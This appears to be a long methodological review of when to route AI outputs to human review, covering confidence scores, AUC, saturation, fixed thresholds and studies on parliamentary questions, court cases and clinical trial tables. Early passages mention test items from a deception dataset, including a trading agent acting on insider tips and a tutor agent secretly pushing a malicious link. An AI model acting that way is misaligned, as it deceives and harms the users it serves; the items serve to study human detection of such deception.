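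Seeing the right answer in a list didn't help much. On the dataset of possibly deceptive messages, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another candidate was right, only 11% of the people who picked a listed answer picked the right one. They didn't know which candidate Sonnet had ranked first, so the reasons it gave for that candidate may have been more persuasive. With Gemini's method, people often had little left to do. On the cultural questions, the model had already answered 96% of the smaller questions.

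In one item, a trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips and mentioned the tips in its report to a manager. The dataset labels the report as not deceptive, and all three people who judged it unaided agreed. Three others, who had seen Sonnet's candidate answers, all called it deceptive, as Sonnet had. Sonnet's confidence was low enough for a fitted rule to send the item to people, but this would have corrected the error only if they hadn't seen Sonnet's answers.

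The comparison has weaknesses. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and can't show that they assigned people at random. Neither assistant could search the web, although the models could when they answered FACTS Search and the cultural questions themselves. Sonnet's suggestions lowered human accuracy on FACTS Search by 26 points, but this is better evidence about assistance without search than about assistance in general.

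In the first study, the AI's suggestions did not reduce how often people corrected its errors. People shown the AI's two most likely answers did 17 points better where the AI was right and 5 points better where it was wrong, though the second difference was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues tested assistance only on low-confidence questions, where unaided people corrected just 19% of the AI's errors, so assistance could not reduce corrections by much. Even on these questions, people adopted the AI's wrong suggestions 61% of the time, not much less than the 77% for right ones.

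They also tried dividing tasks into smaller questions, but on the deception tasks every final answer was wrong. The model had divided up the subject of the conversation instead of the question about the assistant's behaviour. In one case, a tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link, but people received questions about gardening. Shi and colleagues changed their version to keep the smaller questions tied to the task's purpose.

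### Probes and trained routers

A model's activations might provide better signals. Companies rarely give outsiders access to the activations of their leading models, so Shi and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. The model answered about 53% of the test items correctly and unaided people answered about 65% correctly, so a router mostly had to find the items on which to trust the model.

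They trained a probe on Qwen's activations and also fine-tuned Qwen to predict, from the question, its reasoning and its answer, whether the answer was right. On the questions from the first study, the fine-tuned version had an average AUC of 0.73 within datasets, compared with 0.70 for agreement among five answers, a difference that could be chance. On the deception tasks, it did significantly better than agreement, 0.73 against 0.62, and needed only one answer instead of five. Confidence therefore doesn't have to be near chance on such tasks, although this evidence comes from two small datasets and one model.

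A higher AUC still did not consistently improve routing. Each trained method beat both Qwen and the people on some datasets, usually by a point or two, but none did so on all eight. The fine-tuned version used the human answer for nearly all the household tasks and most of the cultural questions, so its results there were close to those of people alone.

One probe was trained to make the prediction that routing requires: whether a person was more likely than Qwen to be right, judging from the question alone. Routing with it sent 95.8% of items to people and got 13 more right than people alone, out of about 3,150. The clearest pattern in its choices was that it often chose Qwen on truth-teller puzzles. It was trained on only 794 questions, so more data might improve it. But human accuracy looks hard to predict, since a separate estimator trained to predict whether a person would be right had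 an AUC of only 0.61.

Shi and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4-mini written rules for routing items by their content. The rules came from the first study's findings about where people had done better, such as questions that a web search can settle and attempts at social manipulation. They did not carry over reliably to a different set of tasks. On average, routing with them was about one point less accurate than the AI alone, a difference that could be chance. It was 5 points more accurate than the AI on possibly deceptive messages and 7 points less accurate on cultural questions.

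### How much follows for expert review

All the human answers in both studies came from online workers. Some of the questions were written for specialists, and a chemist or a fraud investigator might correct many errors that these workers could not. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that results could be very different with experts. The doctors who read ovarian ultrasounds, for example, were more accurate than the models on the cases the models were least certain about.

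The results also depend on the models. The first study used only GPT-5-mini, and the main results of the second come from Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Another model could make different errors or have more informative confidence. A stronger model would leave fewer errors to correct, and people might fix a larger or smaller share of them.

In both studies, people's answers also replaced the model's. If people reviewed the model's answers instead, they could spoil far fewer right ones. On the 122 low-confidence questions, one unaided person corrected 19% of the model's wrong answers and spoiled 57% of its right ones, for a net loss of 11 right answers. If that person had spoiled only 10% and corrected just as many, the result would have been a net gain of about 10. But reviewers who see the model's answer may also correct fewer errors, as the people with Sonnet's suggestions did, so a team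 can't assume that they would still correct 19%.

These are good reasons not to treat the results as evidence that expert review fails. They apply less to how outputs are chosen for experts to review. Experts may fix more errors on deception tasks than online workers would, but confidence with an AUC near 0.5 won't help them find those errors.

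## Models rating their own answers: discrimination close to chance

On the deception tasks, GPT-5-mini's confidence distinguished its correct verdicts from its wrong ones hardly better than chance. Other studies from 2026 report similarly weak results when models rate their own work, though the reasons differ. Some models gave nearly every answer the same high confidence, some gave varied confidence that was only weakly related to whether the answer was right, and one was much more confident when it was wrong.

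### Choosing between two of their own solutions

*Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (Woo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,340 questions each. Eleven were small open models, and the other two were Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Two of the four question sets covered mathematics, one covered common misconceptions and one covered common sense.

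For each question, a model wrote two solutions, the second after being asked for a more creative approach. It then saw both in random order and chose the one it thought more correct. It rated its confidence in that choice from 0 to 100, but did not rate whether the solution was right. Three other language models, which could see the correct final answer, also chose between the two solutions. The first model's choice counted as correct if it matched the majority choice of these three.

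On average, confidence was only half a point higher on the 100-point scale for correct choices than for incorrect ones. In 21 of the 52 combinations of model and question set (40%), it was higher for incorrect choices. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, we would expect this in about 26 combinations, and 21 is within the range that chance would often produce.

Scores only a point apart can still rank outputs perfectly, so a small difference between average scores does not imply a low AUC. JiuZhang3.0-7B gave 54% of its choices a confidence near 50% and another 44% a confidence near 98.5%. It agreed with the judges on 49% of the first group and 58% of the second, which gives an AUC of roughly 0.54. Reviewing choices from the first group would have a lift of only 1.09. Yet this model had the lowest average calibration error of the 13, because for about half of its choices, its confidence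 was close to its actual rate of agreement with the judges.

Many of the choices were also between two correct solutions. Six of the eleven small models solved more than 90% of the problems in one mathematics set, so most of their pairs must have consisted of two correct solutions, and the judges could only prefer one for its style or clarity. All three judges agreed on 53% to 75% of pairs, depending on the question set. Counting only those pairs raised the difference in confidence to 0.008, and 38% of the choices made with a confidence of at least 90% were still incorrect. But judges can also agree about style. The study is good evidence that these models' confidence would not help anyone check the models' preferences between solutions, but much weaker evidence about whether it would help find wrong answers.

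### When most outputs are tied

In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven small open models 524 trivia questions and had them state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. He registered his predictions in advance, including that confidence would be saturated.

On average, each of the seven models gave 91.7% of its answers a confidence of at least 95%. The figure was above 87% for six of the models and 72% for the other. Two models never gave a confidence below 50%, although the seven models got between 24% and 41% of the questions wrong. The AUCs for separating right answers from wrong ones ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, where 0.5 is chance. Confidence was still somewhat informative, since the models' average confidence in a question was moderately related to how hard it was (a correlation of 0.50).

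Cacioli also replaced the percentage with ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This made the models worse at answering the questions, and five of the seven got less than 5% right. Anyone who changes the scale therefore needs to check whether it affects the answers as well as the confidence ratings.

To see what saturation does to a queue, suppose that 970 of the 1,000 outputs in the running example have a confidence of 100% and the other 30 all have 80%. As before, 100 outputs are wrong and staff can check 100. They check the 30 first, then draw the other 70 at random from the 970 tied outputs. With only two levels of confidence,

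AUC = ½ + ½ × (share of wrong outputs at the lower level − share of right outputs at the lower level).

| Wrong outputs among the 30 | AUC | Errors found in the first 30 checks | Errors found in the next 70 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (no better than chance) | 0.50 | 3 | 7.0 | 10 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 6 | 6.8 | 13 |
| 9 | 0.53 | 9 | 6.6 | 16 |
| 15 | 0.57 | 15 | 6.1 | 21 |
| 30 | 0.65 | 30 | 5.1 | 35 |

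All the benefit comes from the first 30 checks, and each later check is slightly less likely to find an error than a random check of the whole batch. If 15 of those 30 outputs are wrong, lift is 5 for a team that can check 30 outputs, 2.1 for one that can check 100 and 1.5 for one that can check 200.

Saturation also limits the AUC. Even if all 30 outputs below the top level are wrong, the AUC is only 0.65, because the other 70 errors are tied with the right outputs. If 300 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, the limit would be 0.55. Some of the low AUCs on the trivia questions may therefore come from how rarely the models lowered their confidence, not from lowering it on the wrong answers. (The limit doesn't apply exactly there, since answers given 95% and 100% are not tied.)

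A team that can review very few outputs may still be able to use a confidence signal that is identical for 97% of inputs, because it never reaches the tied outputs. Cacioli's argument that no system can act on such a signal is too strong for this case. The signal's usefulness to the team depends on how many of the outputs below the top confidence level are wrong. If half are wrong, as in the fourth row, those outputs are well worth checking first despite an AUC of 0.57.

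Confidence ratings that are less crowded together are not necessarily better at identifying errors. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026), small models solved arithmetic problems in several steps, some with an error planted in an earlier step. When asked to rate their confidence, the models used almost only the two ends of the scale, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both ends. Staff who reviewed the low-rated answers first would find about as many errors as if they had picked answers at random.

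Goel and colleagues also trained probes that detected planted errors in earlier steps with AUCs above 0.98. When the same probes were used to predict whether those errors would make the final answer wrong, their AUCs were only 0.47 to 0.53, which is close to chance. A probe can therefore detect faulty inputs very well and still be useless for choosing which answers to review.

### A screen for unusable confidence

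Before computing any gains, a team can check whether a model's confidence distinguishes right from wrong answers at all. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026) tests one such check on 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model did 524 tasks covering areas such as learning, attention and social reasoning. After each answer, the model output two choices: whether to keep or withdraw the answer, and whether to bet on it. Together, these gave a four-level confidence score.

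The screen uses only the first reply. It classifies a model's confidence as invalid if the model keeps at least 95% of its wrong answers, withdraws at least half of its right ones, or withdraws right answers more often than wrong ones by a clear margin. If a model passes one of these thresholds by less than the sampling error, the result is indeterminate.

| Classification | Models | Average AUC | Change in accuracy if only the most confident 70% of answers are kept |
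|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 14 | 0.624 | +3.1 points |
| Indeterminate | 3 | 0.554 | +2.8 points |
| Invalid | 3 | 0.357 | −0.8 points |

The screen seems to predict which models become more accurate when they withhold low-confidence answers. When Cacioli ran it on a random half of the tasks and measured AUC on the other half, the models it classed as valid did better than those it classed as invalid in all 1,000 repetitions.

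However, one model, DeepSeek-R1, accounts for the whole loss in the invalid group. Its accuracy fell by 6 points, while the other two models' rose by 1.4 and 2.3. Without DeepSeek-R1, the group's average AUC is 0.52, about chance. The screen and the AUC are also closely related by construction. The two-level formula above turns the shares of wrong and right answers that a model withdraws into the AUC of its keep-or-withdraw reply. The screen's third test checks whether that AUC is clearly below 0.5, so it would be surprising if the two disagreed. Cacioli acknowledges that the screen and the AUC measure nearly the same thing.

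The accuracy figures may also depend on how the analysis handled ties. Gemma 3 1B had an AUC of 0.483, yet keeping its most confident half of answers raised accuracy by 12.6 points. Cacioli attributes this to the model's low overall accuracy of 60%, but keeping a random half would on average leave accuracy unchanged, however low it started. More likely, many answers were tied in confidence and the analysis took them in file order, with easier tasks nearer the top.

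Qwen 80B Think shows the same problem. It withdrew only 5 of its 524 answers and had an AUC of 0.518. With ties broken at random, keeping the most confident 70% should have raised accuracy by less than half a point, but the reported gain was 2.3 points. Ties may also have inflated the valid group's gain, since the normal-curve model predicts a gain of about 2 points at that group's average AUC and error rate.

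Many sorting programs leave tied items in their original order. If a file is grouped by subject or date, a queue made from a saturated score may consist mostly of one subject or one month, and a test on that file can show a gain or loss unrelated to confidence. Shuffling the file before sorting prevents this in a working queue. In a test, shuffling and sorting many times and averaging the results is better.

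### Confidence that runs the wrong way

DeepSeek-R1's AUC was 0.031, so in almost every pair of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one had the higher confidence. About 71 of the about 95 answers it kept were wrong, compared with only about 6 of the other 429, which it withdrew.

Suppose staff can check 10% of the 524 answers, or 52. A random sample of that size would contain about 8 errors. Staff would find fewer than one error on average if they started with the answers the model withdrew, and about 39 if they started with the answers it kept.

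This model's scores clearly contained information about which answers were wrong, and it may have swapped the meanings of the two replies. Reversing the ranking would turn an AUC of 0.031 into 0.969. But the AUC varied by task, from 0.000 on one type to 0.504 on another, where no ordering of these scores would help. A team that finds inverted confidence should look for a mistake in the prompt or in how it reads the replies. It should reverse the queue only if the inversion also appears in new labelled outputs of the same kind.

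Milder inversions also make review worse. In the normal-curve model with 1,000 outputs, 100 errors and 100 checks, reviewers find 7 errors when the AUC is 0.45 and 5 when it is 0.4, compared with 10 when they choose outputs at random. But in a small labelled sample, a score unrelated to correctness will have a measured AUC below 0.5 about half the time.

### How many labelled errors it takes

The precision of an AUC depends mainly on the size of the smaller group, which is usually the wrong outputs. A test with 50 wrong outputs and 450 right ones has 22,500 pairs to compare, but each wrong output appears in 450 of them, so one unusual error affects many comparisons.

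A standard way to estimate the uncertainty is the formula that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982 for diagnostic tests. If A is the AUC, W the number of wrong outputs and R the number of right ones, the standard error is the square root of

[A(1 − A) + (W − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (R − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (W × R),

where Q₁ = A ÷ (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² ÷ (1 + A). The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the AUC.

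For an AUC of 0.55 measured on 50 wrong and 450 right outputs, the standard error is 0.044 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.64. The score could be slightly worse than chance, or better than many that teams rely on. At the same AUC and error rate, the interval would exclude 0.5 only with about 1,500 labelled outputs, 150 of them wrong.

With 150 errors, the chance of detecting a true AUC of 0.55 is only about 50%, because the measured AUC will fall below 0.55 about half the time. The third column of the table gives the number of errors needed for an 80% chance.

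| True AUC | Errors needed for the interval to exclude 0.5 if the measured AUC equals the true one | Errors needed for an 80% chance of excluding 0.5 | Outputs to label for that 80% chance, at a 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 910 | 1,850 | 18,500 |
| 0.55 | 150 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 0.6 | 38 | 77 | 770 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 18 | 180 |

The last row is a rough estimate because the formula is unreliable with so few errors. When errors are rarer, the number of errors needed hardly changes, but finding them requires labelling more outputs. At an error rate of 1%, collecting 150 errors means labelling about 15,000 outputs.

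The Hanley–McNeil formula also assumes few ties. With a saturated score, comparing the shares of wrong and right outputs below the top level is better. In the second row of the saturation table, those shares are 6% of the 100 wrong outputs and 2.7% of the 900 right ones. This comparison gives the AUC of 0.517 an interval of about 0.49 to 0.54, which is narrower than the formula's 0.46 to 0.58 but still includes 0.5.

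Some reports of inverted confidence are too uncertain to act on because their intervals include 0.5, the AUC expected by chance. Gemma 3 1B's AUC of 0.483 has an interval of about 0.43 to 0.53. Goel and colleagues call a score based on token probabilities mildly anti-predictive because its AUC for predicting failures was 0.411 to 0.417 on two Llama models. They counted a failure only if the model solved the problem without the planted error and got it wrong with the error. The models solved at most about 27 of the 86 problems without the error, which limits the number of failures. Even with 27 failures, the interval around 0.41 would run from about 0.28 to 0.54.

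### Frontier models and coding tasks

More accurate models make fewer errors, so testing their confidence takes more labelled outputs. The next table applies the Hanley–McNeil formula to four of the models in the screening study, all at or near the frontier in early 2026. The error counts come from the reported accuracies.

| Model | Errors in 524 tasks | AUC | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
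| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38 | 0.717 | 0.62 to 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40 | 0.646 | 0.55 to 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 0.617 | 0.51 to 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 | 0.522 | 0.41 to 0.63 |

The true intervals are probably narrower, because a four-level score produces many ties. The first three models are above chance, but there are too few data to rank them reliably. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 97% of its answers, and these were no more accurate than the ones it withdrew. The screen classified its confidence as invalid, but flagged that the model had withdrawn too few wrong answers for a stable classification. Cacioli suggests that models with accuracy above 95% may need more than 1,000 tasks.

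A newer comparison, *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026), includes GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Models read simulated conversations with emergency patients, based on real hospital records, and gave a probability for each of five levels of urgency. *ELICITED* compares each model's confidence in its correct decisions with its confidence in its most dangerous errors, in which it assigned one of the two least urgent levels to a patient recorded at one of the two most urgent. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident in these errors than in their correct decisions. Most of the other models that made at least ten such errors were about as confident in them as in their correct decisions, or more confident.

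That is encouraging for the two frontier models, but a difference in average confidence on one kind of error does not show how many errors a review queue would catch. Neither does the AUC of 0.763 that the paper reports for Claude Fable 5, because it is a class AUC, averaged over the five levels of urgency.

Confidence may also work less well on coding than on answering questions. A comparison of only two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, found that confidence was a useful signal on question-answering tasks but added little on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems. The comparison covered 2,004 decisions across four benchmarks, or about 250 per model on each benchmark if they were evenly divided. Even if half of those 250 were wrong, which is the best case for precision, a measured AUC of 0.55 would have an interval of 0.48 to 0.62. A test of that size could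 rule out a strong signal on coding tasks but couldn't distinguish a weak signal from none.

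## Parliamentary questions and court cases: fixed confidence thresholds

With a fixed threshold, such as "review everything below 0.99", the number of outputs humans review depends on the scale of the model's confidence scores. That scale differs between models, and a new prompt can change it even when the model and its accuracy stay the same.

### One rule, eight configurations

In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to sort 1,200 questions put to the UK Prime Minister between 1997 and 2008 into 21 policy topics. Human coders at the Comparative Agendas Project, which tracks what governments pay attention to, had already labelled the questions, and Yorke counted a label as correct if it matched theirs. She tried eight configurations. The default prompt described each topic, gave a coding rule and six examples, and asked only for the label. Others dropped the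 examples, named the historical period or asked for step-by-step reasoning before the label.

Accuracy ranged from 68.2% to 70.3%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Yorke then applied the same rule to all eight configurations, flagging for review any output that scored below 0.99. The share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. The table compares the default with step-by-step reasoning. The last two rows are calculated from the published figures.

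| | Default | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all outputs | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Share flagged | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy on unflagged outputs | 83.6% | 68.7% |
| Errors among flagged outputs | about 239 of 432 | about 6 of 11 |
| Capture rate | 65% | 2% |

The score was useful in the default configuration, where the queue had a lift of 1.8, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.79 under the normal curves. With step-by-step reasoning, the same rule would have let through about 372 of 378 errors.

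The likely cause is how Yorke's program extracted the score. It picked one token position in the output and took the highest probability the model gave to any valid topic code there. When the model writes its reasoning first, that position may come before the final label. For example, if the model numbers its steps, the program might use the probability of a step number that happens to match a topic code, and the score would have nothing to do with the answer.

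Even if the score were read at the right position, it would mean something different after reasoning. Each token's probability depends on the text before it, so when the reasoning ends with the conclusion that a question is about health, the code for health is very likely to follow, whether or not that conclusion is right. Yorke cautions that her results do not show that reasoning makes models more confident in general. The raw outputs no longer exist, so nobody can extract the scores again from the right position.

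Token scores can also shift when the answer stays the same. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and changed the context in which they measured its score. This changed the gap between stated confidence and token confidence by about the size of the gap itself, and it changed how the token score ranked the answers. Most of their tests used small open models on short questions, but their advice to check a score under the prompt that will be used in practice applies more widely.

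### Errors that all eight configurations shared

A team could do without token scores by running several configurations and reviewing the outputs on which they disagree. Yorke's eight configurations disagreed on 291 of the 1,199 questions with complete results. Those 291 included about 174 of the default configuration's errors, so reviewing 24% of the questions would catch 48% of that configuration's errors. Under the normal curves, using the default's own token score to choose the same number of questions would catch about as many errors, and it takes one run instead of eight.

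All eight configurations agreed on the other 908 questions, but their shared label differed from the human coding on 191 of them. These 191 are about half of the default's errors, and no rule based on disagreement between the configurations could have flagged them. Since all eight use the same model, their agreement is weak evidence that a label is right. Reporting accuracy only on questions where they agree would also be misleading, because it would raise the default's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any labels.

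Some of the 191 may be mistakes or debatable choices by the human coders, since many parliamentary questions touch on several topics. Others look systematic. The human coders had labelled 60 of the sampled questions Public Lands. The eight configurations gave these questions 480 labels, of which only 40 matched. The configurations agreed with one another on about half of the 60 questions, and at most five of those could have had the matching label, so this topic accounts for roughly 25 or more of the 191. A clearer definition of the topic might fix many such errors at once, whereas with a confidence threshold, reviewers might never see them.

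### Thresholds outside a model's range

A threshold can also fail because a model never gives a score above it. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, had language models and three trained people label messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform, using 72 codes for topics such as grading or unit planning. GPT-4o never stated a confidence above 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 would send almost all its labels to review. Its confidence was still informative, since the human coders agreed with 27% of its low-confidence labels and 64% of those in its highest range, between 0.8 and 0.9.

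Gemini 3.5 Flash, by contrast, gave fewer than 9% of its labels a confidence below 0.7, and agreement barely changed as confidence rose from 0.5 to 0.9. A threshold of 0.7 would send few labels to review, and those labels would be hardly more likely to be wrong than many of the ones that skipped it. For Claude Opus 4.8, agreement rose steadily from 17% in the lowest confidence band to 83% at 0.9 and above, so almost any threshold would separate better labels from worse ones.

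No threshold on these scores can reveal a code that the model failed to assign. GPT-4o assigned no code to 40.7% of messages, compared with 2.2% for the human coders. Agreement with people is also an imperfect measure of quality on this task. An expert who compared human and model labels without knowing which were which preferred the human labels in 51.5% of the cases with a clear preference.

Within a model's range of confidence scores, there may be few places to put a threshold. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) tested 25 combinations of model and dataset and found that stated confidence took between 1 and 13 distinct values. GPT-4o-mini gave only two values on one dataset, so a threshold could accept either everything or only the upper group. Rescaling the scores can't separate tied outputs. Asking ten different questions about each item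 and combining the answers produced up to 282 distinct values, but it took ten times as many model calls and sometimes made the classes harder to tell apart.

### Court cases: the same class AUC, different numbers cleared

In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) tried to predict from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. The aim was to clear some cases (accept the predicted outcome without human review) while keeping accuracy on those cases above a minimum. The main comparison used 100 cases with a violation and 100 without.

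Class AUC measures how well scores separate violations from non-violations. It was 0.83 both for Claude Opus 4.8 and for a pipeline with no language model, which scored each paragraph by the words in it and combined the scores. But with an accuracy floor of 95%, the pipeline could clear 42% of cases without human review, while the raw Opus probabilities could clear almost none.

Both results can be true because class AUC averages over all pairs of cases, while clearing cases at high accuracy depends on the two ends of the ranking. Saka notes that the raw model's probabilities were crowded together. The invented sets of scores below, each with a class AUC of 0.83 on 200 cases, show how much this can matter.

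| Group | Violations | Non-violations | Accuracy of the best label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First score, high | 83 | 17 | 83% |
| First score, low | 17 | 83 | 83% |
| Second score, high | 45 | 2 | 96% |
| Second score, middle | 53 | 53 | 50% |
| Second score, low | 2 | 45 | 96% |

The first score can't clear any cases at a 95% accuracy floor, because neither of its groups is accurate enough. The second can clear the 94 cases in its high and low groups, even though it labels fewer cases correctly overall (143 against 166). The AUC for separating right labels from wrong ones is 0.5 for the first score, whose labels are all equally likely to be right, and 0.78 for the second.

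The 42% is probably too high because Saka rescaled the scores to match the outcomes of the same 200 cases used to test the pipeline. If 84 cleared cases contain four errors, the observed accuracy is 95%, but the true accuracy could still be about 90%.

Rescaling can also change which cases clear the confidence threshold, even when it keeps their violation scores in the same order. Suppose it raises one case's score from 0.70 to 0.90 and another's from 0.20 to 0.30. The first case is labelled "violation", so confidence in its label also rises from 0.70 to 0.90. The second is labelled "no violation", so confidence in its label falls from 0.80 to 0.70, and it becomes the first to review. If the raw model's probabilities were not rescaled in the same way, rescaling may explain part of the gap.

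Saka also ran a stricter test of the word-based pipeline on 1,000 cases, repeatedly choosing thresholds on one half and testing them on the other. With a 95% floor, the pipeline cleared 14% of cases at 96.8% accuracy. That accuracy is less impressive given that labelling every case a violation would have been right 89.8% of the time. Saka reports that 96.3% of would-be errors went to human review, but so did 86% of all cases, so the lift was only 1.12.

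The accuracy floor was also unreliable for non-violations, the rarer outcome. Their accuracy fell below it in 46% of the random splits, compared with 1.5% for violations. Each half of the data contained only about 51 non-violations, which is too few to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. That takes at least 59 cleared cases with no errors.

### Choosing the threshold on labelled cases

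A team can choose a threshold using labelled cases without assuming that a confidence of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being correct. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025) developed a procedure in *Trust or Escalate* for language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. The team sets a target, such as 90% agreement with people on the judgements it accepts, and an allowed chance of missing that target, such as 10%. It then tests a list of thresholds on labelled examples, from the highest down.

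At each threshold, the team counts the accepted judgements and the disagreements among them. It then calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate, which is the highest rate that would produce that few disagreements or fewer at least 10% of the time. The team lowers the threshold until the bound exceeds 10%, then uses the previous threshold. An invented example with 500 labelled comparisons shows the steps.

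| Threshold | Accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 6.3% |
| 0.90 | 150 | 8 | 5.3% | 8.5% |
| 0.85 | 250 | 20 | 8.0% | 10.7% |

The team would use 0.90, because at 0.85 the true rate could plausibly be above the target even though the observed rate is within it. The first threshold on the list must accept enough examples to pass, which at these settings means at least 22 with no disagreements.

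True agreement on accepted judgements is guaranteed to meet the target for at least 90% of the labelled samples a team might draw. This guarantee applies to the average over accepted judgements, not to each one or to each type of item. It assumes that the labelled examples are a random sample of the same kind of material the model will judge later, and it treats the majority human preference as correct.

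Jung and colleagues also assume that disagreement tends to fall as confidence rises. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, show that this assumption can fail in practice, including when GPT-4 is the judge. They train a separate confidence estimator that meets agreement targets more often. But if the list of thresholds is fixed in advance, such a failure mainly reduces the number of judgements accepted, because a group of unreliable judgements at high confidence can stop the search early and send many sound judgements to review. The procedure can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes the test, which happens at most 10% of the time.

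### How many judgements the procedure accepted

*Trust or Escalate* tests the procedure on three sets of human preferences, splitting each at random 1,000 times into labelled examples and test cases. Each split had 500 labelled examples for two of the sets and 392 for the third. A cheap model judged each comparison first, and any model whose confidence fell below its own threshold passed the comparison to a stronger one, with GPT-4 last. The table compares this procedure with two simpler ways to set a threshold for GPT-4 alone. Each cell gives the share of judgements accepted, then how often agreement met the target.

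| Test set and target | Threshold equal to the target | Lowest threshold that met the target on labelled examples | Upper-bound procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% | 90%, met in 42% of splits | 58%, met in 48% | 56%, met in 91% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% | 95%, met in 0.1% | 61%, met in 54% | 63%, met in 91% |
| Auto-J benchmark, 80% | 72%, met in 2% | 43%, met in 57% | 43%, met in 90% |

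Setting the threshold equal to the target works only if confidence is well calibrated, and here confidence was much too high. Choosing the lowest threshold that met the target on labelled examples worked about half the time, as expected, because it leaves no margin for chance. The upper-bound procedure met its targets about as often as guaranteed and accepted a similar share of judgements. However, it also used the cheaper models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the threshold rule.

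The guarantee requires no minimum AUC, but a low AUC leaves few judgements that the procedure can accept. On the summaries, GPT-4 disagreed with people 21% of the time, and its confidence score, which averaged its predictions over prompts imitating five annotators, had an AUC of 0.755. Under the normal curves, the best threshold for 90% agreement would accept about 55% of judgements, close to the measured result. With an AUC of 0.7, it would accept 37%, and with 0.6 only about 2%. A confidence score with an AUC of 0.6 can make a small review queue much better than random review, but it can't identify many outputs that are safe to leave unreviewed.

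The procedure controls the accuracy of accepted judgements but doesn't limit how many items people must review. At the 90% target, people would need to review 44% of the summaries, so a team with time for only 10% would have to lower its target. The items left for people may also be harder to judge. On chatbot answers, an average of 90% of human annotators agreed with the majority on comparisons where a model's judgement was accepted, compared with 82% on the rest.

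The guarantee still held when the labelled examples and the test cases came from different chatbots. The procedure met an 85% target in 91% of splits, although it accepted 55% of judgements instead of 63%. A change of chatbot is mild, and a new prompt or model requires new labelled cases.

Labelled cases would also have exposed the faulty scores on the parliamentary questions. With step-by-step reasoning, a threshold of 0.99 would have accepted the model's outputs for about 495 of 500 labelled questions, and about 155 of those outputs would have been wrong. The procedure would have rejected that threshold and, if no higher one passed, sent every question to review.

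## Clinical trial tables and social media posts: other signals for choosing what to review

On the parliamentary questions, disagreement between eight configurations of GPT-4o missed about half of the errors, because all eight made the same mistakes. Disagreement might reveal more errors if the systems read different evidence. Other teams have asked a model to pick the doubtful answers from a list, or have trained a second model to predict the first one's errors.

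### Two agents reading the same trial report

*EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that copies data from published prostate cancer trials into a table with 133 columns, such as trial design, treatment results and side effects. Two AI agents separately fill in every cell. Both run on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, but one reads the whole publication, including page images, while the other reads only the text of pages it finds by searching.

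A third agent extracts the values itself, then sees the other two agents' answers and decides on the final value. A separate step rereads the cited page and tries to reproduce that value. Cells go to human review if the first two agents disagree or if the rereading gives a different value, which happens for only 1.1% of values.

This rule selected 15.6% of the cells.

| System and cells reviewed | Accuracy before review | Accuracy after review |
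|---|---|---|
| Full system, disagreements | 91.70% | 95.22% |
| Full system, same number at random | 91.70% | 93.00% |
| Searching agent alone, same number at random | 92.27% | 93.47% |

The last row is the fairest comparison, because a team that reviews at random doesn't need three agents, and the searching agent alone was more accurate than the full system. Using disagreement to choose what to review gained 1.75 points over using the searching agent alone and reviewing at random.

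The queue held 40% of the table's errors, a lift of 2.6. Under the normal curves, a score with an AUC of about 0.73 would catch as many errors for the same number of reviews. Disagreement's own AUC is only about 0.64, because it sorts cells into two groups without ranking the cells within each group. It therefore can't help a team choose which additional cells to review. Ahuja and colleagues extended the queue to cells that both agents had left empty, which added 47.8% of the table and raised accuracy by another 2.8 points. Reviewing the same number of the remaining cells at random would have raised it by 2.7 points.

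They also report that 27% of the queued cells were wrong. An accuracy of 91.70% suggests a lower figure, because if 8.3% of all cells were wrong, the 40% of errors in the queue would make up only 21% of it. Partial credit probably explains the difference. Each cell's score is the average of its marks for correctness and completeness, each 0, ½ or 1, so a faulty cell can still add to the accuracy. The figures agree if about 10.5% of cells contain an error and faulty cells lose, on average, about 0.8 of the full score.

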